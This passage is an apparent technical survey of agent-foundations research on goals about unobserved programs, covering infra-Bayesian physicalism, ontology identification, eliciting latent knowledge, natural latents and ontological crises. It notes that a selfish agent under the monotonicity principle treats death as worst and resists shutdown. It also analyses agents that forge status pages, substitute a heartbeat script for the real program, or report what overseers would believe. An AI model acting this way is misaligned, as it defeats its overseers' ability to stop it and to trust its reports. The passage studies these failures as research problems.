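X is the set of experienced histories, and *d* ranges over the complete histories that begin with *h*. Suppose one copy of the agent stops after ten steps, and the complete histories that begin with those ten steps have losses between 0.1 and 0.9. The maximum gives this copy a loss of 0.9. The minimum then takes the lowest loss of any copy, so if another copy lasts until the time limit with a loss of 0.4, the overall loss is 0.4.

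On this account, an agent dies when its experienced history ends, which happens if nothing in the universe computes what it would do next. This definition doesn't need an "alive" variable or depend on missing inputs. It also avoids AIXI's problem with the sign of the reward. Death has the loss of the worst possible continuation, so adding a constant to every loss changes the loss for death by the same amount.

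A pause does not count as death, as under the definition based on inputs. Kosoy told Filan that the history continues after sleep or general anaesthesia. An agent is not responsible for what a simulation of it does after someone gives the simulation invented memories, because the agent's policy governs only its actions in histories whose earlier steps the universe also ran. Without this restriction, the agent could not trust its memory and so could not learn.

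Kosoy and Appel checked the theory against the ordinary Cartesian case, where a clean boundary separates the agent from its environment. They prove that a selfish agent's loss is the same as in the Cartesian theory, as long as the environment doesn't simulate the agent on histories that never happen. If a predictor does simulate the agent on such a history, the selfish agent counts the simulation as its own experience.

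The theory has no way to count identical copies, and Kosoy defends this with a series of cases. Two servers that run the same AI in different rooms look like two copies, and perhaps they still do side by side. It is less clear how many copies there are when one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or has thicker wires. She concludes that, for a given history of observations, the universe either runs the agent or doesn't. The agent can still exist twice with different histories, for instance if one copy sees a red room and the other a green one.

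### Goals about things the agent does not see

An unselfish agent's goal refers to programs other than G. One of Kosoy and Appel's examples is an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in the Game of Life. For each number *t*, they take a program that computes the state of one cell after *t* steps from the starting states of all the cells that can affect it. For three steps, this is a square of 49 cells. A finite region of a Game of Life history counts as real if it meets two conditions:

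- It includes every earlier cell state that could have affected the states in it.
- The physical facts fix the output of each program that computes a later state in the region from earlier ones, and these outputs match the region.

The agent's loss is then

$$L_{\text{life}}(\alpha) = \min_{(C,h)} \; \max_{g:\; g|_C = h} L(g)$$

where (*C*, *h*) is a real region with its cell states, and *g* is any complete history that agrees with it. The agent therefore considers the best region that the universe computes and assumes the worst about everything outside it. It doesn't have to observe any of these cells. The grid could be on a computer in another country, and a person who worked through the rules on paper would do just as well.

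Kosoy and Appel suggest the same approach for the diamond example. The designer chooses a theory of physics in which diamond has a definition, and the agent's goal is for the universe to run that theory's computations for a world with a lot of diamond. They haven't worked out how to do this if the theory involves chance. A more obvious difficulty is that simulated diamond would meet this goal as well as real diamond, even if the designer wanted only real diamond. Kosoy accepts this and told Filan that some people may even find it liberating, because it removes the question of whether we live in a simulation.

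P fits the theory better than diamond does, because a simulation that goes through all of P's steps is itself a run of P. To write the goal, a designer could add to R, for each number *n*, a program that outputs P's state after *n* steps on the inputs it receives. The agent's loss would be the share of these programs that the universe does not run.

The theory doesn't distinguish between identical copies of a program, so it can express the goal that at least one copy of P runs, but not the goal that the original process runs or that as many copies as possible run. If the agent moves P to a healthy server, the new process is therefore P. The designer may or may not want a goal of this form.

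The loss also cannot depend on the date T, because it is defined on programs and their outputs, not on the physical state. A run of a million steps counts the same whether it takes a second or a thousand years. The designer can make the loss depend on the date only if P reads a clock as one of its inputs.

Programs whose states the agent can predict are a more awkward case. If P only counts its own steps, the agent knows every output in advance, so P qualifies as running even without a clock. The goal therefore makes sense only if P's states are hard to work out without running P or something equivalent, or depend on inputs the agent can't foresee.

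### The monotonicity principle

If an agent can never rule out that the universe runs a given program, the goal of stopping that program can't guide its actions. Suppose the agent's loss is 1 if the universe runs some program Q, and 0 otherwise. Whatever the agent does, its belief includes a distribution in which Q certainly runs. Its worst-case expected loss is therefore 1 for every action, so it has no reason to switch Q off.

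Kosoy and Appel conclude that the loss function might as well obey a rule they call the monotonicity principle:

$$\alpha' \subseteq \alpha \;\Rightarrow\; L(y,\alpha') \le L(y,\alpha)$$

A smaller α means that the physical facts fix more outputs, so under the rule, running more programs never makes things worse. Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, a red room and a green room. The agent must rank having neither experience as worst and having both as best, but it may prefer either room to the other.

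For a selfish agent, death is therefore always the worst outcome, and extra copies of itself never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding a new world elsewhere can't make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants. Kosoy described the principle to Filan as the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the theory.

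The goal that P keep running already satisfies this principle. A problem arises if the designer adds an exception, such as that P should stop when an authorised person says so. The agent might be indifferent to such an order, but it could not prefer to obey it just so that P stops running.

People do seem to have preferences that break the rule, since most of us can imagine lives or worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel say they are not sure what to make of this, and list four possible explanations, roughly from the most to the least plausible:

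- A perfect physicalist would obey the principle, but people are not perfect physicalists, and nothing in our evolution required us to be.
- The formalism is wrong.
- No agent can be certain about what follows its death, because every death is its first. It may give some probability to an afterlife, which makes death look better than the worst fate it can imagine.
- The principle is correct, and we should accept its consequences.

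Kosoy and Appel also ask how badly an AI would behave if it pursued a user's goals under this principle. They expect the results to be close to what the user wants in most cases. If the only alternative to the destruction of everything were something even worse, the AI would wrongly choose the worse outcome, but by then a lot must already have gone wrong. It might also create separate worlds for users with conflicting wishes, ignoring how bad one user's world was by another's standards. They grant that they may have overlooked other failures.

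### Ogren's conservative bridge transform

Ogren's revision removes the monotonicity principle by replacing the bridge transform with a conservative bridge transform, whose mathematics Ogren credits to Kosoy. The new transform starts from the contributions in Br(Θ) and keeps only those that leave as many answer tables open as possible. It then applies every replacement rule *s* to them, as in the original test, so that the agent is never confident about a program's output unless the universe runs the program. Finally, it adds all mixtures of the results and all smaller contributions.

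In the faulty lamp example, the original transform allows any probability from 0.5 to 1 that the program runs. The conservative transform allows only a probability of exactly 0.5. With the conservative transform, an agent can conclude that a program isn't running, and it can prefer that outcome. A selfish agent also no longer has to judge its situation by its best-off copy.

The drawback is that learning more can now overturn what the agent was certain of. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* acknowledges this with a minimal example that has two possible answer tables and only one physical state. If the agent knows nothing about which table is correct, the conservative transform implies that physics and computation have no connection, so the program is certainly not running. If the agent then learns which table is correct, the transform implies that the program is certainly running.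 The original transform allowed from the start for the possibility that the program is running.

The machine with the scrambled bit leads to the same reversal. As long as the agent's description leaves out the key, the conservative transform makes the agent certain that the program isn't running. An agent that wanted the program off would think it had already succeeded. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar fix in their original work and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn.

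The original transform looks like the better choice for an agent that only has to keep P running, because the agent judges each action by the lowest probability that P runs, and a more detailed description of the world can only raise that probability. The agent needs the conservative version if its goal also includes switching something off, and a lot then depends on how complete that description is.

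### Whether the theory answers the original question

Soares, whose work for MIRI helped to pose the problem of realistic world-models, raised a more basic doubt in an online discussion with Kosoy. He considers infra-Bayesian physicalism a plausible guess and accepts that it can give consistent answers. But he can't see how to derive the formalism from his confusion about when a physical process reflects a computation. He asks, for example, whether he switches to a different algorithm when he drinks alcohol. He also thinks that taking the theory seriously would require him to believe that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state.

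Kosoy replied that she judges a philosophical claim by whether it supports an elegant and coherent mathematical theory, and whether that theory meets reasonable requirements and fits with other theories we trust. She considers explaining people's intuitions useful evidence, but thinks the details of human psychology add a lot of noise.

Soares's point about the universe may be too literal, since the answer tables can represent what an agent doesn't know about mathematics. His question about alcohol is harder to dismiss, and it has the same form as the question of whether P survives a patch. The bridge transform can determine whether the universe runs the old version and whether it runs the new one, but the designer still has to decide which of them is P.

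The transform also relies on Θ to connect P with the right objects. If a hypothesis made a rock's temperature depend on P's output, the transform would count the rock as running P. Filan asked how hard it is to specify the correct connections. Kosoy answered that the agent starts from a prior that allows any connection or none, and narrows the possibilities with evidence. She wants this prior to favour simple hypotheses, which is a new form of the restriction to simple labellings. She and Appel had not defined the prior explicitly, though she thought it would not be hard.

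It is also unclear how well such an agent would learn. Kosoy and Appel did not prove any limit on how much an agent loses while it is still finding out which hypothesis is true. Kosoy expects that such limits exist at least in simple cases, such as when an experiment that loses the agent little would reveal the true hypothesis. In 2025, Ogren still described the lack of a learning theory as the biggest gap in infra-Bayesian physicalism. There is therefore no proof yet that such an agent would ever find out that its server runs P.

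## Finding the program inside a learned world-model

An agent that uses infra-Bayesian physicalism can look for P because its hypotheses connect the outputs of programs with physical states. Most learning agents have no such connection in their world-models, so their designers face the problem that Soares and Fallenstein named ontology identification, and have to work out which parts of the model, if any, represent P.

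AIXI is the extreme case, because any program can serve as one of its hypotheses. The designer knows what such a program's outputs mean, since they have to match the agent's inputs, such as the bits of a status page, but the steps in between have no fixed meaning. One program might track the voltage in every memory cell, while another uses a table of failure rates for servers of the same age. A third might simulate a universe in which a civilisation arises and works out what the status page will show. All three could predict the page equally well. To find P in the third, the utility function would have to locate the civilisation, decode its members' thoughts and pick out their concept of a server.

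Predictions aren't enough to determine whether P is running. A hypothesis in which the status page is truthful and one in which it is forged may predict the same inputs forever, although U should be 1 under the first and 0 under the second. These hypotheses are programs that differ only in how they work inside, and nobody has a general rule for telling from a program's inner workings whether P is running.

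### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, and then computes utility from the model's internal states. Let *h* be the history, *q* a candidate model with prior probability ρ(*q*), and *z* a possible history of the model's internal states. Then

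$$\lambda(h) := \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q) \qquad u(h) := \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, \lambda(h))\; u_{\lambda(h)}(h, z)$$

Here λ(*h*) is the most probable model, and the utility of a history is an average over what might be happening inside that model. The prior favours short models, as AIXI's does, so a model is chosen over one ten bits shorter only if it makes the history more than 1,024 times as probable. Hibbard's models can involve chance. His main example is the dynamic Bayesian network, a list of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others from one time step to the next.

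The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so the function can't refer to a particular variable in the learned model. Hibbard instead has the designer provide a specification, such as a text description, an image or a table of numbers. A matching algorithm then searches the learned model for something that fits the specification. The agent starts with a temporary utility function that rewards learning and switches to the real one when its model predicts well. Hibbard grants that this requires some prior knowledge of the environment, but says that a reward signal does too, because using one assumes that rewards from the environment accurately indicate what the agent should do.

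The environment in his worked example has three yes/no variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The new *s* is 1 if the old *r* and *v* differed and 0 if they were equal, except that it flips with probability 0.01. The agent sees *s* and *v* but never *r*. It can also overwrite both observations with values of its choice, so it has a version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Its utility is 1 whenever its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed".

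The agent can work out that such a variable exists. Its observations usually repeat a cycle of seven patterns, and two yes/no variables have only four possible states, so the environment must contain at least one more variable. The cycle also usually resumes in the right place after the agent has overwritten its observations for a while, which shows that the environment stores the position in the cycle. Hibbard argues that the agent is very likely to learn the true rules, and the specification then matches *r*.

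This agent doesn't use the delusion box. If it looked at *s* one step ago, it knows *r* for certain. If it used the box at that step, it has to rely on the rules and is right only 99% of the time, and the errors build up the longer it goes without looking. An agent that protects P has a similar reason not to forge its own status page, since it can't prevent failures it doesn't notice. It loses this reason if it can do nothing to help P or can predict the server perfectly without looking.

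Hibbard supports his claim with two examples instead of a general proof, and no known algorithm finds the best model in every case. An agent that keeps only the most likely model also ignores the alternatives, unless that model covers them. In the power-supply example, the agent ended up with a probability of 0.75 that the supply was failing and 0.25 that it was sound, so it could ignore the chance that the supply was sound. The largest gap is that Hibbard assumes a matching algorithm without describing it.

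### Three ways to match the wrong thing

Suppose the designer adapts Hibbard's specification to the server, so that P counts as running if *v* = 1, where *v* is the unobserved yes/no variable that the status page depends on.

The match can fail. For example, if the agent predicts the page from one variable with 40 values that summarises the state of the whole data centre, no yes/no variable fits. U is then undefined, and the agent can only stop or keep learning in the hope of finding a match.

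The specification can also match two variables in the model. The page shows "running" only if P's process is alive and a separate monitoring program works, so it depends on two things the agent can't observe. The agent could treat both as equally likely to be the one the designer meant. Suppose that protecting the process gives the process a 0.95 chance of working until T and the monitor a 0.60 chance, while repairing the monitor gives them chances of 0.70 and 0.99. The averages are 0.775 and 0.845, so the agent repairs the monitor, which leaves P's process with a 0.70 chance instead of 0.95. It would do better to ask the designer, at least when the two matches favour different actions, but then it needs a specification of the designer and has to find the designer in the same model.

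A false match is worse because nothing signals an error. P's process sends a regular "heartbeat" message to the monitor, and in all the agent's experience the process and the heartbeat have stopped together. A model trained to favor short descriptions may represent both with a single variable that actually tracks the heartbeat. This variable is the only one that fits, so the agent may replace P with a ten-line script that sends heartbeats.

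The designer could exclude the script by also requiring *v* to affect the server's power consumption, but a program that does useless arithmetic would still pass. Each added condition excludes some substitutes and also makes it more likely that nothing in the model fits.

The designer has an exact description of P, which seems to make P easier to find than most objects. Using one of the definitions of implementation, the designer could search the model for a part whose states follow P's rules on every input. But an agent that only needs to know whether a server is up probably won't store the contents of P's memory, so the search would find nothing in a coarse model. The search might find a match in a very detailed model, but if the agent predicts P's behaviour by going through all of P's steps, its own hardware is running P, and it could satisfy the goal just by thinking about P.

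### Restricted languages, descriptions and causes

One response is to allow only hypotheses written in a language that people can inspect. Dynamic Bayesian networks are general enough to represent any machine with limited memory. They are also causal models, so a utility function can refer to "the cause of the status page", a phrase with no clear meaning for an arbitrary program. If the language also included objects and categories, the best hypothesis might already contain a category for servers, perhaps number 803,844. The designer would then have to find that category, which is a much smaller task than decoding a civilisation.

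The restriction doesn't guarantee that P is visible. The simplest causal network that fits the inputs could simulate another program that simulates the data centre, and P would then be as hidden as before. If the language is too narrow, as with an agent that can only consider worlds of classical atoms, it may be unable to describe the true world directly.

If the model is in a language the designer can inspect, the designer could look for P by description. A carbon atom in a diamond is a thing bound to four others of the same kind in a tetrahedral arrangement, and a program could search a model for that pattern without knowing what label the agent uses. Similarly, P's server might be described as a machine that draws power, stores a file identical to P's code and answers requests as P would. The designer needs to know in advance roughly how a model would represent files and requests, but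 the agent can then rerun the same search whenever its model changes. However, the description also fits anything else with the same pattern, including a test machine on which engineers keep a working duplicate of P.

The designer can also identify P by its effects, by recording a thousand responses that certainly came from P and defining P as whatever caused them. This works even if the designer can't describe the server, but every response has a long chain of causes, including P's process, the network card, the cable, the user who sent the request and, on some hypotheses, a distant machine that simulates the agent's surroundings. The designer can narrow the choice by asking for a common cause of two different effects, such as the responses and the power readings. That excludes the cable but still leaves the user, whose requests also make the server draw more power.

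### The pointers problem

All these methods assume that the designer knows what the match should be. John Wentworth questioned this in *The Pointers Problem*, which argues that human values are a function of latent variables in people's own models. A latent variable is a variable that can't be directly observed but that a model uses to explain observations, like *r* in Hibbard's example.

In Wentworth's opening example, an AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. Of two such worlds, one has a genocide taking place in a distant country. Unless the AI happens to draw attention to it, the person won't notice and will rank the two worlds about equally, despite preferring the one without the genocide. *The pointers problem distilled* explains that an AI that relies only on such feedback will optimise people's estimates of what they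 value, and so will treat suffering nobody can see as acceptable.

"P is running" is a latent variable in the designer's model. The designer has never observed it directly, only pages, logs and blinking lights. The goal can't be defined as the designer's belief that P is running, because a forged page that fooled the designer would then satisfy it. The designer wants the goal to be about the server itself, but the idea of a process on a server belongs to the designer's model, and a better model may not contain it. If the designer thinks that each process lives on one machine, while the agent's more accurate model spreads the same work over three data centres, the agent's model may have no variable that corresponds to "the process".

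The problem would therefore remain even if the agent were honest and its model perfectly transparent. A person who could read every variable in the model would still have to decide which combination of them counts as the program, much as the designer had to decide whether a patched program is still P.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Suppose the agent's model does represent whether P is running, and the designer wants a truthful answer. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. In their setup, one network, the predictor, learns to predict sensor readings. Engineers then train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal states, but they can only grade its answers to questions that people can check.

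Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator reads the predictor's representation of the server and outputs whether P is running. A human simulator predicts what an engineer would believe after seeing the same readings and outputs that. If the engineers train on 10,000 cases in which the status page was correct, both reporters get every case right, and another million such cases would not distinguish them. If P has stopped but a forged page shows it running, the translator outputs "stopped" and the simulator outputs "running".

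Engineers can stage some forgeries, inspect the server, and grade the reporter's answers against what they find. This eliminates a reporter that imitates someone looking at the page, but not one that imitates someone who has also inspected the server. That reporter answers wrongly as soon as a forgery is good enough to survive the inspection. Choosing the shorter reporter isn't a safe remedy either. The translator gets longer as the predictor's ontology gets further from ours, which makes the simulator more likely to be the shorter of the two.

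### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that every agent in one broad class has a world-model to search. An agent outside that class might have only habits that happen to work. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that every state is reachable from every other, that the rules never change, and that the agent observes the state completely. A world-model here is an estimate of each transition probability *P*, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

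Goals in this setting are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, or choices between such sequences. The agent follows a deterministic policy, and for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The theorem says that for *n* > 1 the policy alone determines estimates with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

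The proof extracts these estimates by giving the agent either-or goals. For instance, the agent can aim for a restart command to work at most six times in ten attempts, or for it to work more than six times. Its first action shows which outcome it is pursuing, and a competent agent pursues the likelier one. By varying the threshold of six, an observer can estimate how often the command works without looking inside the agent.

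With *n* = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error for a transition of probability 0.5 is at most about 0.11. But if the server crashes with probability 0.001 at each step, the bound on the error is about 0.007, seven times the probability. So an agent this competent could still have learned nothing useful about the crashes that would bring P to an end. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited horizons or imperfect success rates need not learn low-probability transitions. They also prove that even optimal agents need not have learned any transition probabilities if they only pursue goals for the very next step.

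The test of the method used a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and agents trained on random experience of varying length. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the average error of the recovered model was low. This error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the depth of goals the agents could handle.

This is good evidence that capable agents know how their environments behave. It helps less with finding P than it may seem to, because the method starts from a list of states the observer can already recognise. If "P is running" is on that list, the designer can already tell when P is running. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent that sees only part of its environment must learn about latent variables.

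The result also matters for defining P by its effects. If two variables change in the same step, transition probabilities usually don't reveal which one causes the other. An agent could therefore achieve all its goals without learning whether P's process causes the heartbeat or the heartbeat causes the process, unless some action affects only one of them.

### Variables that different models share

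Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions under which one model's variables must also be present in another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if Λ meets two conditions:

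$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

The left condition, mediation, means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known. The right condition, redundancy, means that either observable alone is enough to work out Λ. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions. We can estimate it from any small region, and once we know it, the detailed movements in two distant regions are unrelated.

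Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. X₁ trivially accounts for everything it shares with X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

The results also hold approximately. If one latent satisfies mediation to within ε₁ bits and another satisfies redundancy to within ε₂ bits, the mediating latent determines the redundant one to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. Wentworth and Lorell check this with a coin of unknown bias that Carol flips in two batches of 1,000. Either batch usually shows whether heads or tails is in the majority in the other, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

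Now let X₁ be an hour of the server's network traffic and X₂ an hour of its power readings. "P is running" fails the mediation condition, because both logs also depend on how busy P is. But it nearly meets the redundancy condition, since either log shows whether P is running, and that is enough for the theorem. If each log leaves 0.01 bits of uncertainty about whether P is running, then any latent variable with which the agent fully explains the connection between the logs leaves at most 0.02 bits. The agent's model would then contain the answer in some form, even if its ontology were very different from ours.

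The theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't show how to find it, and Wentworth and Lorell note that working out which words go with which latents is still hard. Forgery is a more serious difficulty, because both logs record only whether P appears to be running. If there is one chance in a thousand, when both logs look normal, that someone has stopped P and forged them, this adds only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty. That is well within the error that an approximate theorem allows, but all of it concerns the case in which the designer most needs the right answer.

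Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the idea from a single variable to a whole system of concepts. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, explains it using the example of an information desk. A clerk answers questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk has to fetch every notebook with any of those tags. A good system minimises the amount of text the clerk fetches, whichever questions come up.

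*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin toss selects a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two in that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". If three notebooks each store one complete word, a clerk answering a question about two words must read four bits, because both notebooks include the topic. If one notebook stores the topic and three others store the remaining choices, the clerk reads only three bits, which is the minimum.

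Eisenstat proved that systems that do well enough by this measure must roughly agree. Gillen and Chiang (2026) write in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* that, in the perfect case, a concept taken together with all the broader ones above it is a function of its counterpart in the other system, and vice versa. They also show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case. Condensation can therefore handle a variable like "P is running" that shares its logs with other variables, such as how busy P is or whether the room is overheating.

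Demski points out that a perfect condensation doesn't always exist, even approximately, and that the theory ignores how much computing is needed. A real agent might use a variable because it is quick to calculate. Two agents can also summarise the same thing with variables that don't match one to one. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* gives the example of a random walk, a path that goes up or down by chance at each step. One person might summarise it by its height at the midpoint and the quarter points, and another might choose different cut points. A few variables in one summary then nearly determine each variable in the other, but none matches it exactly. If P is like this, the designer's one variable corresponds to several of the agent's, and the designer has to find all of them and the rule that combines them.

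### Reading variables out of trained networks

Researchers who look for world-models in trained networks usually train a probe, a small program that predicts some fact about the world from the network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues cite work by Li and others that recovered the state of a game board with a probe. Researchers then change the activity that seems to represent the board and check whether the network behaves as if the board had changed. Engineers could similarly find activity that may represent "P is running", switch that activity off, and see whether the agent tries to restart P. Richens and colleagues warn that a trained probe leaves some doubt about whether the world-model is in the network, in the probe or in both together.

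Kirchner tested condensation on real networks. In a four-layer language model trained on the three-word data, a single weighted sum of the internal activity recovered the topic with 100% accuracy. In larger tests, Kirchner compared three ways of splitting activity into candidate concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activity varies most, and random directions served as a control. Condensation's score measured how well each set of features captured what different positions in the text share.

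On artificial data with seven hidden yes/no concepts, each true 15% of the time, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the ideal score. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, both with a small model and with GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The result reversed in a task where the one concept was which of 50 possible words had come first. The autoencoder's best features were precise, such as "the first word is gym", and each was active about 2% of the time, while principal component analysis produced vague features that were active about 20% of the time. Four features active 2% of the time carry at most about 0.56 bits of information about the word, compared with up to 2.9 bits for four active 20% of the time.

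So whether a tool finds a variable depends on whether the variable has a form the tool can detect. "P has stopped" is a rare yes/no fact, which suits an autoencoder, but an autoencoder would probably split "which of 50 servers is running P" into 50 fragments. These are one person's exploratory experiments, with about a dozen adjustable choices, and no method found anything useful on random web text. Kirchner also hasn't tested the central claim, that two good sets of concepts agree.

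Simple probes have some theoretical support. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a language model's internal representation of a text is a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of hidden concepts given that text. If "P is running" were one of those concepts, a weighted sum of the representation's components might recover the model's probability for it. But one of the conditions is that the text leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts. A convincing forged status page violates this condition, because the same text could appear whether or not P is running.

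## Carrying the goal over when the world-model changes

A designer who has found P in the agent's world-model may lose track of it as the agent keeps learning. Suppose the goal refers to a variable with two values, "off" and "running". The agent later adopts a better model in which P can also be suspended or run for weeks without visible output. The utility function assigns no number to these new states, so the agent can't evaluate plans that lead to them.

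De Blanc calls this situation an ontological crisis. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* also applies the term to people, such as a believer who loses faith in God and finds that goals based on that faith no longer make sense. De Blanc proposes translating the agent's utility function into the new ontology. A designer could instead prevent such crises by fixing the agent's ontology forever, but de Blanc points out that this would make the agent weak.

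### De Blanc's method

De Blanc works with finite-state models whose states are hidden. At each time step the agent takes an action *x*, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. The old state and the action determine the probabilities of each new state, and the new state alone determines the probabilities of each symbol. A model with *n* states therefore consists of an *n*-by-*n* matrix T^x for each action, and one matrix A with a row for each sensor symbol and a column for each state. Every column is a probability distribution. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ must have the same actions and sensor symbols.

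The original utility function U gives a number to each state of O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the new states back to the old ones, and scores each new state by the old states it corresponds to:

$$(U \circ \phi)(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\, U(i)$$

φᵢⱼ is the probability that new state *j* corresponds to old state *i*. The map goes from new to old so that every new state gets a score. A map from old to new could miss some new states.

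De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should match their states nearly one to one. He therefore requires each model to be able to simulate the other, a relation that computer scientists call bisimulation. This takes a second map from old states to new ones, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. The test for an action has four steps:

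1. Take a state of the new model and translate it into the old model with φ.
2. Apply the action in the old model.
3. Translate the result back with φ⁻¹.
4. Compare it with the new model's own prediction.

De Blanc also runs the test with the two models exchanged, and he compares their sensor predictions. He then chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total discrepancy:

$$J = \sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

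D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of each matrix. For a column *p* and its approximation *r*, the divergence is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over all entries. It is 0 if the two columns are equal, and infinite if *r* gives probability 0 to an outcome that can happen.

The last two terms of J use A₀φ and A₁φ⁻¹, where de Blanc's paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹. The paper's products are undefined. In his example, φ⁻¹ has four columns but A₀ has three rows. His prose correctly compares A₀φ with A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ with A₀. Sensor symbols don't need to be translated back because both models share them. His program presumably used the correct version.

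In a 2011 online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a reader asked why de Blanc chose this measure, which isn't symmetrical. It gives about 0.64 when an even chance is used to approximate a 99% chance, but about 1.61 when a 99% chance is used to approximate an even chance. De Blanc always treats a model's own matrices as the true distributions, which determines the direction of the comparison, but he doesn't explain why he chose the measure.

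### The corridor

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps those that reduce the discrepancy. The runs started from random values and reached several local optima. The table gives the best result of ten runs, and where one position corresponds to several, it shows their probabilities in brackets.

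| Position, counted from the left | From the new corridor to the old (φ) | From the old corridor to the new (φ⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|
| First | First | First |
| Second | Second | Second (0.715), third (0.270) or first (0.014) |
| Third | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) | Fourth (0.715), third (0.283) or first (0.001) |
| Fourth | Third | Fifth |
| Fifth | Fourth | The old corridor has no fifth position |

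φ matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and splits the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner positions. U is 1 only at the old right end, and only the new right end corresponds to it, so the new utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

The simulation is less accurate in the middle. If the agent is in the middle of the five positions and moves right, it reaches the fourth. Simulated through the old model, the same move leads to the fourth position with probability of only about 0.36 (0.503 × 0.715), and to the right end with probability of about 0.50.

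De Blanc remarks that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to the identity matrix, which means that translating a state there and back nearly recovers it. His printed φφ⁻¹ has an error in row 1, column 3, which gives the probability that the third old position comes back as the first. De Blanc gives 0.137, but this can only happen through the new left end, so the entry should be 0.001. The printed column also adds up to 1.136 instead of 1. The corrected entry brings φφ⁻¹ closer to the identity, which supports his remark. But φ⁻¹φ is not as close to the identity as he suggests. The middle position comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, because five states can't all stay distinct when translated into four.

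The corridor is an easy case because the goal concerns a position with its own sensor symbol. The term that compares A₁ with A₀φ is 0 only if the new right end corresponds to the old one, so the sensors alone are enough to carry the goal over. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the new utilities would be (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The middle position would have about half the utility of the second only because the search split it between two old positions.

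De Blanc says his method is too slow for large ontologies. He leaves open how to extend it to continuous models, to models with different time steps, and to agents whose sensors or motors have changed. Another reader in the 2011 discussion thought it was premature to look for an algorithm, because choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical questions.

### How a silent run can count as "off"

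The same method can go wrong for P. Suppose the old model has the states "off" and "running", and the new one adds "suspended" and "running silently". The agent has one sensor, which shows whether P has recently produced output and is wrong 1% of the time. To keep the arithmetic short, the agent can only wait, and waiting doesn't change the state. The table compares a match by appearance with the one a designer would probably want.

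| New state | Chance that the sensor shows output | Match by appearance | Intended match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.01 | Off | Off |
| Running with output | 0.99 | Running | Running |
| Suspended | 0.01 | Off | Off |
| Running silently | 0.01 | Off | Running |
| **Total discrepancy J** | | **3.3** | **7.8** |

The match by appearance predicts the sensor perfectly. Its only penalty, 3 ln 3 or about 3.3, comes from translating states there and back, because "off" now stands for three states and the translation back recovers each with a probability of one third. The intended match translates states back more reliably, but it predicts output from a silent run with a probability of 0.99 when the true probability is 0.01. That mismatch alone adds a penalty of about 4.5.

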